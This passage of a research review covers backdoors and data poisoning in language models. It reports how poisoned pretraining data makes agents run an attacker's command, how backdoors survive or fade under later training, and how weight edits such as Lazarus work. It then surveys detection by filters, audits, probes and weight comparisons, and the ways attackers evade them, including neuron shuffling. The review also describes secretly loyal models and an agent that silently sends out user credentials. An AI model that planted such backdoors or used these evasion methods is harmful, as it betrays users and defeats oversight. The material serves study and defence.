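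They tried four attacks, each in its own set of models:

- **Gibberish.** After post-training, the trigger still made the models produce gibberish on up to 100% of prompts.
- **Prompt theft.** The trigger made the model repeat the text it had been given, which could include private instructions. In all but the smallest model, this leaked more than a hand-written extraction prompt did on clean models.
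- **Biased beliefs.** With no trigger at all, the models leaned towards the attacker's side in comparisons of products or facts, such as which of two printer brands is more reliable.
- **Jailbreaking.** The trigger was supposed to make the model answer harmful requests, but the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones.

The result on beliefs seems to conflict with the experiment by Graf's team, in which supervised fine-tuning removed nearly all the bias that planted comments had caused. But the two kinds of poison were very different. Graf's team planted prose, while Zhang and colleagues used conversations between a user and an assistant, with 40 differently worded questions about each pair. Those conversations are much closer to how people later question a chatbot.

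The failure of Zhang and colleagues' jailbreaking attack doesn't show whether safety training would have removed a jailbreak that worked. They found that their models had never learned the behaviour properly and couldn't give coherent answers to harmful requests even before any safety training. Souly and colleagues nevertheless cite the result as agreeing with their own finding that post-training removes backdoors.

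The gibberish attack also persisted with much less poison. It clearly worked when 0.001% of the data was poisoned (1 million tokens), but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). This fits the results of Souly and colleagues, whose gibberish attack worked with about 420,000 poisoned tokens and failed with about 168,000. Their models had no post-training, so this very simple backdoor may need little more poison to survive post-training than to form.

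### A malicious command that survives agent training

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues reported the first case in which poisoned pretraining data made a finished agent run an attacker's command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Training the largest took four and a half days on 16 Nvidia H200 processors.

They then turned each model into an agent that works through a command line, using clean data at every stage. Supervised fine-tuning used about 150,000 examples, a mixture of terminal commands, general instructions and safe answers. Preference learning used 9,369 pairs of answers to teach the model to prefer the safer answer in each pair. For reinforcement learning, the model practised on 200 command-line tasks that software could check.

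The researchers tested a rare trigger and an ordinary one. The rare trigger was a string they hid in a snippet of text, such as a log or a chat message, attached to a routine task. The ordinary trigger, a folder path containing a company's name, appeared in the user's own request. The tests used only paths that were absent from the poisoned documents. The backdoor worked as well on these as on paths that were in the documents, so the models had learned the general pattern rather than a list of paths.

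The table gives results for the more effective of two ways of writing the poison, at a dose of 0.1%. Each figure is an average of three training runs. The columns for individual stages give the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference learning | After reinforcement learning | Finished agent, single attempt |
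|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare, 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare, 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7% is the share of prompts on which the agent succeeded at least once in 32 attempts. A single attempt by the same agent succeeded 50.9% of the time, which is still high enough to make the backdoor serious.

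The gap between the two measures is larger for the rare trigger, which succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of prompts but in only 1.8% of all attempts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance, 32 attempts would succeed at least once on 1 − 0.982³² = 44% of prompts. The actual figure is much lower because the successes were concentrated on a few vulnerable prompts. A deployed agent would meet the trigger in different tasks, not 32 times in the same one. Over 32 independent tasks like those in the test, an attacker would have about a 44% chance of at least one success, so the 10.5% figure understates the risk over many encounters. It also overstates the risk in a single encounter, which is 1.8% on average.

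The first column is a poor baseline because the models hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the test, so they could fail for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. This could explain why supervised fine-tuning appears to have strengthened the backdoor, and it means the figures don't show how much of the backdoor that stage removed. They do show that preference learning and reinforcement learning removed little, but both stages were small and neither gave the model examples that contradicted the backdoor.

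The success rates rose with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but that is a long extrapolation from three small models. Final rates also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seeds. For the ordinary trigger in the 1.7-billion-weight model, they ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs. The agents were also weak. On ordinary test tasks, the largest gave exactly the expected command only about 12% of the time, with or without poison. A more capable agent might learn the backdoor better, or might detect that the command makes no sense.

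### Stating a rule works better than demonstrating it

The poisoned documents were written in two ways. Some demonstrated the attack through fake chats in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. Others stated the rule linking the trigger to the command in ordinary technical prose, for instance in a note describing a change to some software. Stating the rule was more effective. After all the training, the 4-billion-weight agent that had read stated rules produced the command on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger, compared with 3.2% for the one that had read demonstrations. With the rare trigger, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

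Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a habit of responding, which clean chat training later overwrites, while statements teach something more like a fact. Clean training shows the agent how to use its tools but never corrects the false fact. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The researchers wrote the statements in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so greater variety could account for part of the difference. The chat format could also matter, because they put the demonstrations in 32 public templates but left out the one the agent would use, since an outside attacker wouldn't know it. Demonstrations can also survive when the payload is simple, as Zhang and colleagues show with their gibberish attack.

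The comparison between triggers has a similar problem. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set something up, where downloading and running a script is a natural next step. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as checking whether files had changed, and the researchers had removed tasks that involved downloading or installing. Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from how well the command suited the request rather than from the trigger. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a trigger that tends to appear in suitable requests.

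Hu and colleagues don't report a test in which setup requests mention a different company's folders, where the ordinary trigger would be most likely to activate by mistake. In the false-activation tests they do report, the finished agents never produced the command on 300 standard command-line prompts, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the routine tasks without the rare string. Clean models never produced it.

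### Below a dose of 0.1%

A dose of 0.1% is unrealistic for the largest corpora, so the results at lower doses matter more. Hu and colleagues tested the rare trigger in the 4-billion-weight model, using stated rules and a single training run for each dose:

| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | At least one success in 32 | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
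| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

Cutting the poison to a tenth almost eliminated the backdoor. The last row shows about 22 successes in 32,000 attempts, spread over 14 prompts, compared with about 13 successes on 8 prompts in the row above, so the slight rise is probably chance. Some trace of the backdoor survived, because the agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger. But an attacker would need many encounters to benefit from a success rate of 0.07%.

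Hu and colleagues tested the attack with 250 documents, the number that was enough for a gibberish backdoor, in five runs covering all three model sizes and both triggers. It failed in every run, scoring 0.0% after post-training.

Counting documents makes the two experiments look more different than they are, because the documents differ in length. Judging by the figures, Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 for Souly and colleagues'. The closest match in tokens to the 250 gibberish documents is therefore Hu and colleagues' run with 2,500 documents. With a similar amount of poisoned text, the gibberish attack worked reliably, but the command attack hardly worked. The attacks had different payloads, and only the command attack had to survive post-training, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences explains the result.

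Hu and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-weight model on only 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents, and the rare trigger succeeded on 20.8% of prompts after all the post-training. When they trained the same model on 100 billion tokens with ten times as much poison, the success rate never exceeded 9.4% in three runs. The extra clean text may have weakened the backdoor, or the 20.8% result may have been chance. Either way, nobody has yet shown that a fixed number of poisoned documents can plant a command that survives post-training regardless of the corpus's size.

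### What clean training removes

Clean training does weaken backdoors, but how quickly depends heavily on what the clean data contains. Souly and colleagues studied this with the backdoor that makes a 6.9-billion-weight model switch from English to German. In one experiment, they trained the model on five batches of pure poison near the end of its pretraining and then continued with clean web text for roughly the last thousand steps. The attack success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean steps:

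attack success rate after t clean steps ≈ a − b × log(t)

The constants a and b are the backdoor's starting strength and the speed of its decline. On a curve like this, training from step 100 to step 1,000 weakens the backdoor only as much as training from step 10 to step 100 did. Each further equal reduction takes ten times as much training, so a backdoor can remain partly effective for a long time.

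How the poison was mixed into training also affected how long the backdoor lasted. Souly and colleagues compared three mixtures of poisoned and clean batches, all of which had produced attack success rates near 100%. One backdoor initially faded faster than another but was stronger after 3,000 steps of training on clean data. A test soon after poisoning therefore doesn't measure how durable a backdoor is. The researchers decline to draw a general rule from only three mixtures.

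Fine-tuning on clean data had a stronger effect. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger, putting all the poisoned examples at the start of the run and harmless ones after them. After about 100,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

The order of the data explains why this is consistent with their finding that adding harmless data has almost no effect on how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. Poisoned examples scattered through the dataset keep reinforcing the backdoor until the end of the run, but when all the clean data comes last, nothing reinforces the backdoor during that stage. The same is always true of pretraining poison once post-training begins.

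Examples that directly oppose the payload weaken a backdoor much faster. To imitate safety training for the language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, which did not require knowing the trigger. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought the attack success rate below 30%. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through general instruction training on 52,000 examples.

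The method required knowing the payload, which limits its use as a defence. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, so normal safety training works against any backdoor that unlocks them. But almost no normal training examples teach an agent not to run a specific command when it sees a specific folder path. This may be why Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived preference learning and reinforcement learning so well, although the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

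Whether a backdoor survives probably also depends on the model and how the attacker planted it. Souly and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's service fine-tunes only a small set of weights, which might make a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo easier to remove. *Sleeper Agents* found the most durable backdoors in large models whose trainers had taught them to deceive. Teaching a model this way requires control of a training run, which an insider could have but an outside attacker who posts a few hundred web pages does not.

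### Do weight edits survive?

There is much less evidence on whether direct edits survive later training. Jiang and colleagues state that their backdoor remains effective after users fine-tune the model, because the edit changes only a small part of it, but their main experiments measure the edited model as the attacker would release it, before any fine-tuning. *BadEdit* reports that its backdoors survived fine-tuning and instruction tuning, but in GPT-2-XL and GPT-J-6B, which are older models without safety training. Zeng and colleagues report no test of Lazarus after fine-tuning, compression or merging, though all three are common among downloaded copies.

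There is a theoretical reason to expect Lazarus to survive fine-tuning. An edited neuron with activity a and output weights v contributes a × v to its layer, so the gradient for v is

∇v = a × g,

where g is the gradient that reaches the layer's output. On ordinary text, the attacker has made a almost zero, so ordinary training examples give v almost no push. The weights that control the gate also receive very little, because the gate is nearly flat when it is closed. Fine-tuning would mostly change other neurons and leave the backdoor alone.

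But that argument isn't enough to predict the result. Common optimisers enlarge the steps for weights with small gradients, so the edited neurons could still drift. Fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, and the gate has to detect the trigger in the vectors those layers produce. If the vectors change enough, the gate could stop opening, or start opening on the wrong text. An experiment would settle this with fairly little work, since the attack already exists for models of 8 to 31 billion weights.

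Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which means rounding it to one of a small number of values, only 16 with 4 bits. If these values are 0.01 apart, raising a weight by 0.05 moves it five places, so the change survives rounding. Raising it by 0.001 changes the rounded value only about one time in ten. Individually, the large, concentrated weight changes of Lazarus should therefore survive rounding better than the tiny ones that fine-tuning spreads over a whole model. But the effect of fine-tuning doesn't necessarily disappear, because across thousands of weights the occasional jumps of 0.01 add up to roughly the same total shift as the original changes, with some added noise.

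Merging is probably the greatest threat to a Lazarus edit. It combines the weights of two or more versions of a model, in the simplest case by averaging them. Suppose someone averages an edited model with a clean one in which the same neuron's weights are small enough to ignore. This halves all three of the edited neuron's weight vectors. The neuron's output depends on the product of the three, so its push towards the payload token falls to about ½ × ½ × ½, or one eighth. A rank-one edit like ROME's changes only one matrix, so averaging would roughly halve its effect. An attacker could compensate by making the edit stronger, but that could disturb ordinary output and make the edited weights easier to notice.

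None of the three editing papers reports a test with quantization or merging, so these are predictions from the arithmetic. An attacker who redistributes models can also merge or compress the model before adding the backdoor, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive either step.

### From one model to the next

A backdoor that survives every stage of training still exists in only one model. When the developer trains a replacement from scratch, nothing in the old weights carries over. An insider who edited the old checkpoint has to gain access to the new one and edit it too.

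Planted text can last much longer. Web archives keep old pages after their owners have removed them, and developers can reuse a cleaned corpus for several models. One poisoning could therefore affect several generations of models, and models from several companies that use the same archive. The attacker may also be able to keep the payload current. In the attack of Hu and colleagues, the command downloads a program from the attacker's web address, and the attacker can replace that program at any time. But the attacker must keep control of the address for years, and new filters may remove the text before a later model is trained on it. If a developer finds the poisoned documents, deleting them from the corpus protects every model trained on it afterwards.

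Corrupted weights can still affect a successor if the developer uses the old model to produce training data for the new one. The simplest way this can happen is that the backdoor activates while the old model is generating examples. Suppose an agent records 1 million task runs, the trigger appears in one of every 10,000, and the backdoor works 92% of the time. The new training set would then contain about 92 examples of the attack, unless a filter removed them. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to plant a different backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, so 92 could be enough. If the trigger appeared in one of every million runs, the dataset would probably contain one example or none. Rare activation makes a backdoor hard to catch, but it also makes the backdoor unlikely to pass to the next model this way.

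Traits can also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to those traits, which Cloud, Le and colleagues called subliminal learning in July 2025. They gave a model a preference, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequences that broke the format and trained another copy of the same original model on the rest, and that copy also became fond of owls. Misaligned behaviour spread in a similar way. The effect depended on the two models having the same or closely matched starting weights. From a shared starting point, a small training step towards the first model's outputs also tends to move the second model's weights towards the first's, including the part responsible for the trait.

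This gives some protection when a developer starts a new generation from fresh weights, because the old and new models no longer match. It gives much less when the new model is built on the same base. *Phantom Transfer* reports that a poisoning attack adapted from the effect can work between different models, so changing the base may not always be enough.

A Lazarus edit is unlikely to be inherited this way. Its refined version barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text, so ordinary outputs contain almost no trace of it for a successor to learn. A secret loyalty that influences many of a model's answers would leave a much stronger signal. Subliminal learning could pass on such a loyalty without any example that a reviewer would recognise as disloyal, though the original experiments tested only simpler traits.

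## How each kind of corruption can be detected

Corruption can leave evidence in a model's training data, behaviour or weights, but few investigators can examine all three. Someone who downloads a model has its weights but seldom its training data, and a customer of a hosted service can only send it prompts.

| Route | Evidence in the data | Evidence in behaviour | Evidence in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
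| Data poisoning | The planted text, if the developer kept the corpus | The payload, if a tester hits on the trigger | Traces of the backdoor, but no clean version of the model to compare |
| Fine-tuning tampering | The bad examples, if the investigator can get them | The same | Differences from the original model, usually spread over many weights |
| Direct weight editing | None | The same | Differences in a small part of the model, if a trusted earlier copy exists |

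### Why data filters need near-perfect recall

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents that it catches. If an attacker plants N documents and the recall is r, then N × (1 − r) of them get through. An attack that needs 250 documents in the corpus therefore requires

N = 250 / (1 − r)

planted documents. That is 2,500 at 90% recall, 25,000 at 99% and 250,000 at 99.9%. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation in tokens for an imagined model with 5 trillion weights and 100 trillion training tokens. Even against a filter with 99.9% recall, the attacker would need only 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the corpus.

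Although the percentage is tiny, reaching it would take a lot of work. If only about 4% of planted comments survive ordinary cleaning, as Graf and colleagues' figures suggest, an attacker would need more than 6 million successful posts to get 250,000 documents as far as the poison filter. A filter that good would stop most attackers. But the formula assumes that the filter's chance of missing one document is independent of whether it misses the others. An attacker who finds a style of text that the filter always misses can write every document in that style and would again need only 250 documents.

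False alarms are the other problem. A training set of 100 trillion tokens contains 100 billion documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. A filter that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would flag 100 million of them, far too many for staff to read. The developer could delete them all unread and lose little, but would never learn that somebody had attacked. If the filter wrongly flagged 10% of clean documents, deleting every flagged document would also hurt the model.

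Banerjee and Aarne consider finding poisoned examples more tractable when defenders know the payload than filtering in general, because there may be few kinds of catastrophic behaviour to search for. They still list as an open problem whether defenders can find the responsible examples reliably.

### Fine-tuning data that looks innocent

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a language model to read every example. Lamerton and Roger tested this approach on samples of the data behind their secretly loyal models. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random transcripts from each dataset for concern from 1 to 5. Where poison made up 12.5% of the data, 5 of the 7 transcripts with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, 3 of the 5 top-rated transcripts were poisoned, and at 3.125%, 1 of 3 was.

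These numbers are very small, though a single hit can be enough to start an investigation. The monitor's task was also easy, because the poison included conversations in which the assistant encouraged extreme acts such as political violence.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model, the teacher, to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday instructions briefly. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns associated with the target, and every answer in which a language model detected even slight favourable sentiment. The remaining answers looked like ordinary short answers, such as a temperature conversion, but other models trained on them still acquired the teacher's preference.

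The researchers tested 11 defences that work on the data, and none stopped the attack consistently. Their main filters flagged between 0.1% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Two of these filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, so they did little better than guessing. Another filter was a language model that was told the target, the method and which model had written the data. After it had filtered the data, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism as its favourite in 66% of tests, compared with 64% when the researchers had deleted examples at random.

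When a different model rewrote every answer in the training data, the share of answers naming Ronald Reagan fell from 78% to 24% in GPT-4.1 mini, but only from 80% to 60% in the larger GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues call these reductions marginal in their summary, but the first is large. The bias may lie in small habits of wording that mean nothing in any one example, which would explain why a reader judging examples one at a time can't see it. The researchers haven't identified the features responsible, and they didn't test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

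Inductive backdoors evade inspection of the training data in another way. The Terminator model in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* generalized to a trigger and a payload that were both absent from its training data, so searching that data for odd strings or harmful answers would find nothing.

Banerjee and Aarne wrote that they knew of no technique for detecting such backdoors. Draganov and colleagues have since had partial success with filters they ran on two datasets from the inductive-backdoors work, one of facts about Hitler and one about Israeli dishes. A language model that knew about the attack caught every poisoned example in both, with almost no false alarms. Counting unusual words caught every poisoned example in the Hitler dataset and none in the other. The language model's test was generous because real defenders won't have a description of the attack, but Phantom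 Transfer still went undetected in the same test.

### Why benchmarks miss a conditional backdoor

If a trigger appears in a share q of ordinary prompts, the chance that a test of n prompts contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a trigger occurs once in 100,000 prompts, a benchmark of 10,000 questions has about a 9.5% chance of containing it. Even if the trigger turns up, it spoils one answer and lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points. A trigger made of three random tokens will almost never turn up, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ such strings.

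*SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that behaves normally until its system date reads 2026, after which it also sends out the user's credentials. According to a summary in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the agent did this in at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in its visible reply. Standard alignment benchmarks missed this behavior. A monitor that inspected the agent's tool calls caught it, as did a statistical check of the weights and a method called high-temperature probing.

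Testers can sometimes expose a backdoor without its trigger by raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Raising it from 1 to T changes the odds between two tokens from R to R^(1/T). If the token that starts the payload is normally 10,000 times less likely than the usual one, it is only 100 times less likely at a temperature of 2, so a tester who collects many outputs is much more likely to see it. This works only if the backdoor has made the payload a little more likely even without the trigger. A refined Lazarus edit, which forces a command through a few otherwise dormant neurons, leaves almost no such trace.

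### Auditing secretly loyal models

Auditors can also question a model directly, and in May 2026 Lamerton and Roger tested how well this works on a narrow secret loyalty. They trained Qwen2.5 assistants with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights on 60,237 synthetic conversations. In some, the assistant encouraged a user's extremism in favour of one politician. The rest were near misses, in which it refused. They also penalised each model for drifting from the original on everyday chats, which kept its other behaviour normal.

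The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations meant to activate it, but in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extremism and 1% of conversations about another politician. A 7-billion-weight model trained without the refusals was much less precise, showing the loyalty in 22% and 19% of those last two groups, respectively.

The researchers then audited the models with five fixed techniques:

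- asking the model about its loyalties
- writing the start of its answer and letting it continue
- writing the start of a private planning note
- prompting it without the usual chat format
- letting it write both sides of a conversation

Each technique was repeated with different amounts of inside knowledge, and 30 responses were collected each time. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty, or when they knew what kind of conversation activated the loyalty but not whom it served. Auditors who knew the name of the politician it served did slightly better, with a best result of 17% from questioning the 7-billion-weight model directly.

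Zero detections in 30 responses could still hide a true rate of nearly 10%, but the pattern held for every technique and every model.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. Its scores hardly separated loyal models from untrained ones until they gave it both the politician's identity and the activating condition. Then it elicited the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But the untrained 1.5-billion-weight model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, so the behaviour alone is weak evidence that a model was trained to be loyal.

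Comparing several politicians is more informative. When the auditors put different names into the same prompts, the fixed techniques detected loyalty to the true principal in 18% of responses and to four other politicians in 4% to 8%. In principle, an auditor could test a list of suspects this way, but covering 100 possible principals and 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations. The search would also fail if the right pair of principal and condition wasn't on the list.

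The audits failed partly because the loyalty didn't appear reliably. Versions trained on more diluted poison showed it in 55% to 65% of the researchers' own test conversations but in only 3 of 300 Petri audits. An attacker with more resources could probably make the behaviour more reliable, which might also make it easier to find.

Simple biases are easier to detect by questioning the model. Draganov and colleagues asked their pro-Reagan models questions such as what their favourite thing was, and a judge suspected something was wrong in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The same questions worked much worse when the bias depended on a trigger.

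### Reconstructing the trigger

Investigators who have the weights can try to recover the trigger. Microsoft released a scanner for this in February 2026. It requires no knowledge of the trigger or payload, and it runs the model without training it. The scanner prompts the model with the formatting markers of its chat template, which can make the model repeat fragments of memorised training data. The model tends to repeat poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner then picks out suspicious phrases from the output and tests each as a possible trigger.

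The model's attention should treat a true trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The trigger should also make the output far less random, as measured by entropy, which is about 10 bits for a thousand equally likely continuations and zero for a single certain one. Fragments of the trigger should often activate the backdoor too.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a good result, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 21%. Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion weights and warns that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response.

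How well the scanner works also depends on how the backdoor was inserted. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorised poison in a backdoor they had trained themselves. If the backdoor was inserted through a calculated weight edit, the model may have no poisoned examples to recall. Poison from pretraining could also be difficult to detect, because Souly and colleagues found that later clean training makes a model respond more precisely to the trigger, so fragments of the trigger may stop working.

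Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that requires neither memorisation nor a known trigger. They take a public model they believe is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations, the vectors inside the network, on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor, because the trigger isn't in those prompts. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for the ones where the activations differ most.

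Prompts related to the trigger also stand out, so a defender can notice a theme without guessing the trigger. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this behavior scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and related prompts that didn't trigger it scored 3.7 above. The scores were closer, at 7.0 and 3.7, for a backdoor that required the user to claim to work for the federal government and ask for a policy position. The researchers had added some groups of related prompts to the test set by hand. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a trigger like one company's folder path.

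*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a defender could recover the triggers of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found it. Instead, they produced general-purpose jailbreaks, which work whether or not a model has a backdoor.

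A cruder method did pick out the trigger. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens on some 150 prompts each and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But they had put the trigger into the pool themselves, so the test shows only that a defender who tried the trigger would recognise it. Testing the whole pool takes 3.6 million responses, which is feasible for a small model, but testing every pair of tokens from it would take 86 billion.

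### Probes that watch for the trigger

Another way to use a model's activations is to wait for the trigger and raise an alarm when it arrives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how MacDiarmid and colleagues did this in 2024 with the sleeper agents that Anthropic had built. Their detector, called a linear probe, is a single direction u in the model's internal space. For each input x, it computes

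score = h(x) · u,

where h(x) is the activation vector at a chosen layer. A high score means that the model is probably about to misbehave. The researchers could find a useful direction without any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* attributes this to the large gap between the activations for triggered and ordinary inputs, which shows up along many different directions.

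Such a probe can't show that a model is free of backdoors before release, because it has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. It might also work less well on backdoors trained to avoid detection. Lamerton and Roger point out that this is unsettled, and they didn't try probes on their own models.

A good detector also does not necessarily show how to remove the backdoor. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, and found features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Switching off many of these features rarely stopped the change of language, so the features registered the trigger without controlling the response.

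### Comparing a model with a trusted copy

An investigator with a trusted earlier copy of the model can subtract its weights from the current ones. If nobody has authorised any training since that copy was made, every difference is suspicious, and a Lazarus edit shows up as a handful of altered neurons. Zeng and colleagues recommend the comparison even for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning changes almost every weight, but only slightly, so their edits would still stand out.

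Finding a backdoor created by fine-tuning is harder, because the harmful changes are mixed in with harmless ones. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared detection methods on backdoored versions of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. Their best method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, finds the directions in which each layer changed most, and lists the words those directions make more likely. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that identified the backdoor was among the first ten.

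The researchers knew which trigger to look for, while a real auditor would have to recognise it in long lists from many layers. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. A version of their method that looks for the trigger ranked it as high in a control model as in a backdoored one. The method had detected that the control model had seen the trigger in training, which isn't evidence of a backdoor.

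Attackers can evade each type of comparison. If they penalise the model during training for drifting from the original on ordinary text, methods that compare outputs or activations on such text mostly fail. They can evade weight comparison by shuffling the neurons in a feed-forward layer. The layer adds up its neurons' contributions, so their order doesn't affect the model's behaviour, but subtracting one model's weights from the other's then compares unrelated neurons. Output and activation methods still work after shuffling, but none of the methods resisted both kinds of evasion.

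When pretraining data is poisoned, there is no clean counterpart to compare the model with. The developer may have earlier checkpoints, but if the poison was scattered through the corpus, all but the earliest have learned from some of it. A checkpoint old enough to be clean differs from the finished model in nearly every weight because of normal training. To make a clean counterpart, the developer would have to know which documents to leave out and then repeat the whole training run without them. Methods that don't need a clean counterpart therefore matter most here. Activation matching is one candidate, since it can use a public model from a different family.

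### The Lazarus audits

Zeng and colleagues tested whether AI auditors could spot their edits without a trusted copy. They collected 114 edited checkpoints, all variants of the same three models, and 103 clean public ones. They gave each file to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in separate sessions of up to two hours. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model but had no hint of the trigger, the payload or the location of the edit.

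| Auditor | Edited, flagged | Edited, called clean | Clean, flagged | Clean, called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

In the remaining cases the auditor reached no decision or the audit failed. Astra never declared any checkpoint clean, so it can only flag suspect checkpoints. Opus gave clear answers more often, but it judged 47 of the 114 edited files clean, so a clean verdict from Opus is weak evidence that a file is unedited.

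The researchers also built a cheaper detector that computes five numbers from the last feed-forward layer. Two came from studying how the language models had found the edits, and they measure how extreme a neuron's weights are compared with its neighbours'. The other three follow from the way Lazarus works:

- whether the two sets of weights that control a neuron's activity point the same way
- whether its output points towards one particular token
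- whether that output is unusually strong

A simple statistical model combines the five numbers into a probability that someone has edited the checkpoint. Zeng and colleagues fitted it on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. It caught 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints in the test set (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%).

Those rates probably make the detector look better than it is. The edited files in both groups came from the same three models and the same method, so the test files closely resembled the ones it was trained on. With only 31 clean files, the actual false alarm rate could be from about 2% to 26%.

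The detector will probably also miss other kinds of edits, because it examines only one layer and looks for a neuron that stands out. A rank-one edit such as ROME usually changes a matrix in the middle of the network, outside the layer the detector examines. Fine-tuning can create a backdoor through tiny changes to almost every weight, without making any neuron stand out. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only their own family of edits.

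### What a flag is worth

The usefulness of a flag also depends on how common corruption is. Suppose a model hub scans 100,000 checkpoints and one in every 1,000 is corrupted in a way that the detector can recognise:

- Of the 100 corrupted checkpoints, it flags about 91.
- Of the 99,900 clean ones, it flags 9.7%, or about 9,690.
- The share of flags that are correct is 91 / (91 + 9,690), or about 0.9%.

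More than 99 of every 100 flags would be false. The scan still helps a little, because a flagged checkpoint is about nine times more likely to be corrupted than one picked at random. Astra's flags are more reliable, since it raised only one false alarm in 103 clean files. At the same base rate, about 7% of its flags would be correct, though one false alarm is too few to estimate this reliably.

For half of the detector's flags to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 9.7% to about 0.09%. Confirming that rate would require testing it on more than 3,000 clean checkpoints with no false alarms. Adding a second detector could help if it made different mistakes from the first. It would help much less if both missed the same kind of corruption or reacted to the same harmless oddity.

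The base rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true rate on public hubs could be far lower. A model is much more likely to be corrupted if its developer already suspects a break-in, so the same flag would be much more likely to be correct.

### Do edits leave forensic traces?

Banerjee and Aarne treat direct changes to a model's weights as a lower priority than data poisoning, partly because they expect such changes to leave "clear forensic signatures". In their two examples, pruning sets weights to conspicuous zeros, and adding random noise raises the model's loss sharply above the value logged for that checkpoint.

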